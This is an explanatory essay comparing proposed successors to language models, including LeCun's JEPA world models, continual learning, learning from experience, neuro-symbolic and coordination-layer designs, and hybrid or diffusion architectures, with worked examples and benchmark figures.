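LeCun's design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the steps for a robot. An encoder $E$ turns an observation $o_k$ into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor $P$ takes this embedding and an encoded action $g(a_k)$, and guesses the next embedding. The encoder then processes the observation that really followed. Training tries to minimise

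$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average of }\bigl\|P(E(o_k),g(a_k))-E(o_{k+1})\bigr\|^2+\lambda\,R(E)$$

The first term is the prediction error. An encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same output, but the predictions would then be useless. This failure is called collapse. The second term, $R(E)$, prevents it by penalising embeddings that bunch together, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

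To plan, the robot predicts the results of several sequences of actions and compares them with the embedding of its goal. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the position of a cup along a table in centimetres. The cup is at 2, the goal is 7, and the predictor has learned that a push of 3 moves the cup by 3.

| Imagined pushes | Predicted positions | Final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | 5, then 8 | 1 |
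| 2, then 3 | 4, then 7 | 0 |
| 5, then −1 | 7, then 6 | 1 |

The planner chooses the second sequence, makes the first push, and checks the cup's position again. If the cup is at 3.5 instead of 4, the planner makes a new plan from there. None of this requires words or a picture of the future table.

LeCun objects that a pure language model doesn't search for an answer in this way, because it just produces one token after another. He accepts that writing many answers and selecting the best is a form of search, but he considers it very primitive and wants the search to take place among embeddings.

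The number of possible images does not by itself rule out generating video. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible passages of 1,000 tokens, yet language models can generate text because they predict one token at a time. Developers can divide video into pieces too. LeCun says the results are poor, but they have improved. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It generates up to a minute of video and is designed to keep the scene consistent in three dimensions. A generator can be useful if it produces one plausible future, even if it gets the leaves wrong. Generating the leaves still takes computing power, so JEPA could be more efficient for robots.

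### What JEPA systems could do by late 2026

AMI Labs has disclosed little about its own systems, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun saying that the V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in videos. Most of the published evidence comes from small robot models.

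One of these, LeWAM, learns to predict states and choose actions at the same time. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) compares it with earlier JEPAs at planning from images. The success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects. On long tasks it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so the model still failed more than half of them. Planning was also about 32 times faster.

In December 2026, researchers from the Chinese company 智澄AI, Tsinghua and Stanford released JEPA Dots, which also takes instructions in words. 凤凰网's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) reports that the model, which has only about 39 million parameters, succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on 40 simulated tasks it had trained on. That is impressive for its size, as two other small robot models scored 78.7% and 82.8%. However, a larger robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, had already reached about 97% on the same benchmark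 in 2025. It has about 7 billion parameters and was built from a vision-language model, so it inherited a language model's parameters.

JEPA Dots also shows what role language might have in such a design. Suppose a robot is about to lift a red cup from a table that also holds a blue one. The result should be the same whether the user asked for the red cup or the blue one. If the instruction enters the shared embedding, it can distort the prediction. JEPA Dots therefore uses two paths. The world-prediction path gets the robot's history and the proposed action, but no words. The action path also gets the instruction, which a small frozen language encoder called MiniLM first turns into numbers.

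MiniLM learned from a larger network trained to predict text, so JEPA Dots contains a language model of sorts. Without MiniLM, the robot could not identify which cup the user wanted, but it could still predict the result of a lift equally well. *AI for the Real World* describes a similar role for text in AMI's plans, as the interface to physical work.

These results are good evidence that a compact world model can help control a robot. They provide hardly any evidence about the best human reasoning, because none of them tests whether a JEPA can prove a theorem or design an experiment.

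### Next-token prediction as a special case of JEPA

LeCun's own research also connects the two designs mathematically. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that next-token prediction is a kind of JEPA. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and has a vector $w_x$ for each possible next token $x$. Its loss on the correct token is

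$$-\ln p(x)=-h\cdot w_x+\ln\sum_v e^{h\cdot w_v}$$

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The first term pulls the embedding of the text towards the embedding of what follows it. The second prevents collapse. If every token had the same vector, the model could only guess, and with 100,000 tokens its loss would be stuck at $\ln 100{,}000\approx 11.5$.

Balestriero and LeCun think language models are trained on the wrong pairs of text. A language model learns to predict a document's continuation from its beginning, and the two share style and word choice as well as subject. Two captions that different people wrote for the same photograph share only the scene, so training a model to match them should teach it more about the scene.

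One test measures how closely text models agree with an image model about which things are similar. For each of 1,024 image–text pairs, it finds the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counts how many are on both lists. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters had an overlap of 18.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, had 15.4%. On the same collection of texts, training on good pairs matched next-token prediction's agreement with the image model using 42 times fewer training samples, though only 14 times fewer tokens.

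Agreement with an image model is a narrow measure because it doesn't measure the ability to generate text, including programs, which Qwen has and the text JEPA lacks. The theorems also don't cover world models that learn to predict the effects of actions. When Balestriero and LeCun built an image captioner, they connected image encoders to a language model to produce the sentences.

### The argument from compounding error

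LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models are bound to fail on long answers. If each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens,

$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.00005$$

or 0.005%.

The arithmetic is right, but the model can often recover from an error. A reasoning model may detect a wrong sign in a calculation and redo it, and an agent may run a program and fix the bug that made it crash. If the system detects and corrects a share $r$ of its errors, the probability becomes $\bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^n$.

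| Share of errors repaired | Chance of a correct 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. If each line had a 0.1% chance of containing an unrepaired error, the chance that every line was correct would be about $10^{-7400}$. The proof exists because Lean rejects wrong steps and Claude and Alpöge could replace them.

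This reply is strongest when something reliably detects mistakes. LeCun's argument therefore remains a reasonable warning about long tasks without feedback, but it doesn't show that predicting tokens is a dead end.

Errors also compound in JEPA. A robot planning 50 steps ahead feeds each predicted embedding back into the predictor, so small mistakes grow, as *H-JEPA* (2026) acknowledges. The paper's remedy is a hierarchy in which a higher level plans a few long steps and a lower level works out the movements within each one. With five options at every step, there are $5^{50}\approx 10^{35}$ possible 50-step plans, but only 3,125 plans of five long steps.

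But in a hierarchy, a poor high-level subgoal can mislead the levels below it, as *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out. A better planner raised success by up to 8.8 percentage points on some long tasks without changing the world model. In the cup example, the robot avoids much of this problem by looking at the table after each push. A language agent similarly checks its work by running its code, so both designs depend on feedback.

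### The argument from a child's data

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In a keynote to computer vision researchers in September 2026, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* published in Chinese, LeCun put all public text on the internet at about 30 trillion tokens. At roughly three bytes each, that is

$$3\times10^{13}\times 3\approx 10^{14}\text{ bytes}$$

One person would need about 400,000 years to read it. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. Over 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life, the total is

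$$2\times10^{6}\times 16{,}000\times 3{,}600\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\text{ bytes}$$

By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has received slightly more data than the online text that could be used to train a chatbot. (The published text of the talk gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years have only about 35,000 hours. A figure of 16,000, or 11 a day, fits LeCun's total.)

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly all of them repetitive. That many bytes of text would fill more than 250 novels. Children blind from birth still have touch, hearing and a brain shaped by evolution, but they learn to talk and reason with almost no visual data, so that data cannot be essential to reasoning.

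LeCun's better example is driving. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of recordings and still cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere. LeCun argues that the teenager learns easily because 17 years of experience with moving objects have built a world model.

The example is a good reason to train on video and physical interaction. It doesn't show whether the model should predict pixels or abstract states. Developers can also add video to a model that already predicts text. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* notes that $10^{14}$ bytes is only about 15,000 hours of video, or the amount people upload to YouTube in half an hour. OpenAI and Google have access to that supply, as does AMI.

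### Hassabis and Pachocki: a large predictor at the core

Demis Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AI needs a model of the physical world, but expects it to develop from today's methods. In the January interview with Kantrowitz, he said he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which may include images and video as well as text. Hassabis was unsure whether these models would be the only component, and leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs.

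Hassabis regards Google's video generator Veo as a step towards a world model, because it has to represent how liquids and objects behave to produce a realistic scene. Google plans to combine its separate models for text, images and video into one. A world model might then become part of the successor to today's language models, instead of the language model becoming part of a world model.

This plan could still fail to reach AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a sceptical forum post, points out that researchers have worked on the missing abilities for decades. They were already publishing papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, in the early 1990s. A problem's age is weak evidence that it will last much longer, as mathematicians found this year, but it is a good reason not to treat the missing abilities as routine engineering.

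Jakub Pachocki considers the large predictor even more important. He describes its training as simpler and less interpretable than the methods that make use of it. In this view, reinforcement learning and tools could make a successor much more useful, but most of its intelligence would still come from predicting data.

In reply, thezvi argues that a measure of pretraining leaves out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 does show that making better use of a predictor can matter as much as improving it. But all of OpenAI's models started with a predictor, so their progress doesn't show that one is dispensable. Pachocki's argument would also apply to a system trained mostly on video, which would be a predictor but not a language model in the sense of a network trained mainly on text.

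### Continual learning: changing a model without damaging it

Hassabis and many of his critics say current models lack continual learning. A language model can use a note an agent saved yesterday, but its parameters usually stay the same until its developer trains a new version. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that putting personal data in the model's context window is only a first step. He wants experience to change the model itself, and said in January that nobody had worked out how to do this.

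The difficulty is that many facts share the same parameters. Take a tiny model with two inputs and the output

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and starts with $w_1=w_2=1$, so it correctly gives 2 for the input $(1,1)$. It must then learn to give 3 for $(1,0)$. Training only on the new example raises $w_1$ to 3, so the model now gives 4 for $(1,1)$. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Training on both examples can lead to $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, which fit both. But retraining a large model on everything it has learned each time it learns something new would take a great deal of computation.

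Another approach stores new knowledge in parameters that the old knowledge rarely uses. Lin and colleagues tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a language model a memory with many slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. Ordinary training on new facts lowered the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%. Updating only the selected slots lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

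That is a large improvement, but remembering facts is easier than learning a job. A useful assistant would have to keep learning for months, decide which experiences to trust, and change how it works without losing earlier skills. An 11% loss would also be serious if it happened after every batch of new facts.

For now, agents write notes to themselves. This has worked better than many critics expected, as the long software projects of the past year show. A note can record that a customer prefers short emails, but it probably can't teach the model a craft that takes practice. If researchers solve continual learning by updating a trained language model, the new system will start with that model's parameters and gradually diverge from them.

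### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes agents that learn over a long stream of actions and observations, with rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide measurements. Because human writing records only what people have already discovered, a system that imitates it may struggle to go further, while an agent that runs experiments is not limited to what people already know.

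Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as the view that computation, rather than hand-crafted assumptions, has driven progress in AI. Many people took the success of language models as confirmation, because the models learn so much from so few built-in rules. Sutton disagrees because their training depends on an enormous stock of human knowledge, and he thinks they are the wrong place to start.

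AlphaGo Zero did learn from nothing but the rules of Go, but an AI that writes proofs would have a much harder start. Suppose a correct first step takes 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A network that picks tokens at random has one chance in

$$100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$$

of writing it. Even if a trillion different steps would do, the chance is still one in $10^{88}$. AlphaProof avoided this problem by learning from human text and proofs first, and Silver and Sutton use it as an example of learning from experience. For Silver's version of the idea, then, a language model may be the starting point. Sutton's stricter version needs another way through the early stage, and infants suggest that one exists, though evolution gave them a considerable head start.

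### Marcus's symbols and Chang's coordination layer

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables. A rule for multiplication works as well for two 300-digit numbers as it does for 17 × 24. A network trained on examples may be accurate on short numbers but fail on long ones. Bakshi cites Marcus and Ernest Davis for the argument that recognising statistical patterns is not enough to generalise this reliably.

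Events have partly supported Marcus. Lean and code interpreters are symbolic systems, and they make many of the best AI results reliable. But the neural network came up with the ideas in those proofs, and developers attached ordinary tools to it instead of designing a new kind of AI. Marcus would have a stronger case if a system with symbols built into its reasoning beat a language model with a code interpreter at the same cost. Hassabis is also interested in hybrids, and gives AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold as examples.

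Chang (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chang agrees with LeCun that language models provide only System 1, but thinks AGI needs them to provide it. System 2 would be a separate layer that selects the knowledge relevant to a task, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, remembers earlier commitments, and decides when a group of agents should settle on an answer or refuse to give one.

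Chang shows how much selection matters with two false sums, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, which use the minus sign to mean addition. After seeing them, every leading model tested answered 8 − 3 with 11 instead of 5. Chang scores how strongly examples like these hold the model to a rule as

$$S=\rho_d-d_r-\gamma\log k$$

Here $\rho_d$ is the support for the rule, $d_r$ measures how unstable the answers are, $k$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows the rule with the higher score. A few examples can change which rule that is, but too many can lower a rule's score if the penalty rises faster than the support.

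The experiment is good evidence that context can switch a model between abilities it already has, but weaker evidence that a separate layer must do the switching. Chang classifies even a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning as System 1, so better reasoning inside the network could never count against the theory. Some of the supporting data come from GPT-5.1, which is about a year old. The success of simple loops on Lean proofs also suggests that a general model can take over much of the coordination.

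### Designs that change or replace the transformer

A successor might also be a language model with a different architecture. Sam Altman expects someone to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier recurrent networks, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. In a transformer, full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

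*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* treats this as a mathematical limit and cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues. But their proof assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis, which AI disproved in October when it disproved the weaker version. The proof therefore no longer rules out a faster exact method, whether or not anyone has found one.

Replacing attention completely makes models worse at some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared transformers with models based on Mamba, a recurrent design with a fixed-size memory. The models had 8 billion parameters and the same training data. Pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but were worse than transformers at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard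 tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. Kimi K3 has since combined recurrent and full-attention layers at 2.8 trillion parameters, so hybrids also work at a much larger scale.

Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time, so they don't have to write from left to right. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes versions with up to 100 billion parameters. Its developers converted them from ordinary language models because training from random parameters would have cost much more. These models still use transformers and learn by predicting text.

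### The Frankle–Rush bet

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine learning researchers, have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Frankle wins if one does. Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?* put the chance of this at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. A similar question on Metaculus stood at 90% in February 2025, though with only 16 forecasters.

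Frankle should win easily if hybrids count as transformer-like, because no model without attention is known to lead the main benchmarks. If they don't count, the result is less certain, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models. Manifold's traders had already asked about Jamba, an early hybrid. The gap between 64% and 90% may therefore come partly from different readings of "transformer-like".

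A win for Frankle would show that attention has lasted longer than Rush expected. Neither result would show whether language models will be part of a later AI. Even if Rush wins, a network without attention can still learn mainly by predicting text.

### What each proposal would keep

The proposals imply different relations between today's language models and a later AI, and different findings would count against them.

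| Proposal | Relation to a language model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: JEPA world models | Replacement for planning, perhaps with a small language component for instructions. Next-token prediction is a special case of the training method | Text-and-video predictors plan physical tasks as well for the same cost |
| Hassabis: foundation model plus breakthroughs | Main component, or the whole system | A system without a large foundation model reasons better |
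| Pachocki: a predictor and ways to use it | Main component, if the predictor learns mostly from text | An equally capable system gets little from large-scale prediction |
| Continual learning added to a trained model | Inherited weights | A fresh network learns as well for the same total cost |
| Silver: experience after human data | Inherited weights, or an aid that developers later discard | Learning from experience stalls near human level |
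| Sutton: experience from the start | Replacement | Systems that start without human text never catch up |
| Marcus: networks joined to symbols | Component | A network alone generalises as reliably |
| Chang: a coordination layer | Component | A general model coordinates itself as well |
| Hybrid and diffusion designs | Still a language model, sometimes with inherited weights | A design trained mainly on something other than text overtakes them |

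Most of these proposals would keep a language model, but counting them is a poor way to predict the result. Several come from people whose companies sell language models, while LeCun's company depends on their falling short. Cost is a better reason to expect reuse, because attaching a trained model to a new system or continuing to train it costs much less than recreating its knowledge. Sutton's approach would have to make up for that advantage, and so would LeCun's wherever the system needs knowledge of what people have written. A robot that only moves cups may need little of that knowledge.
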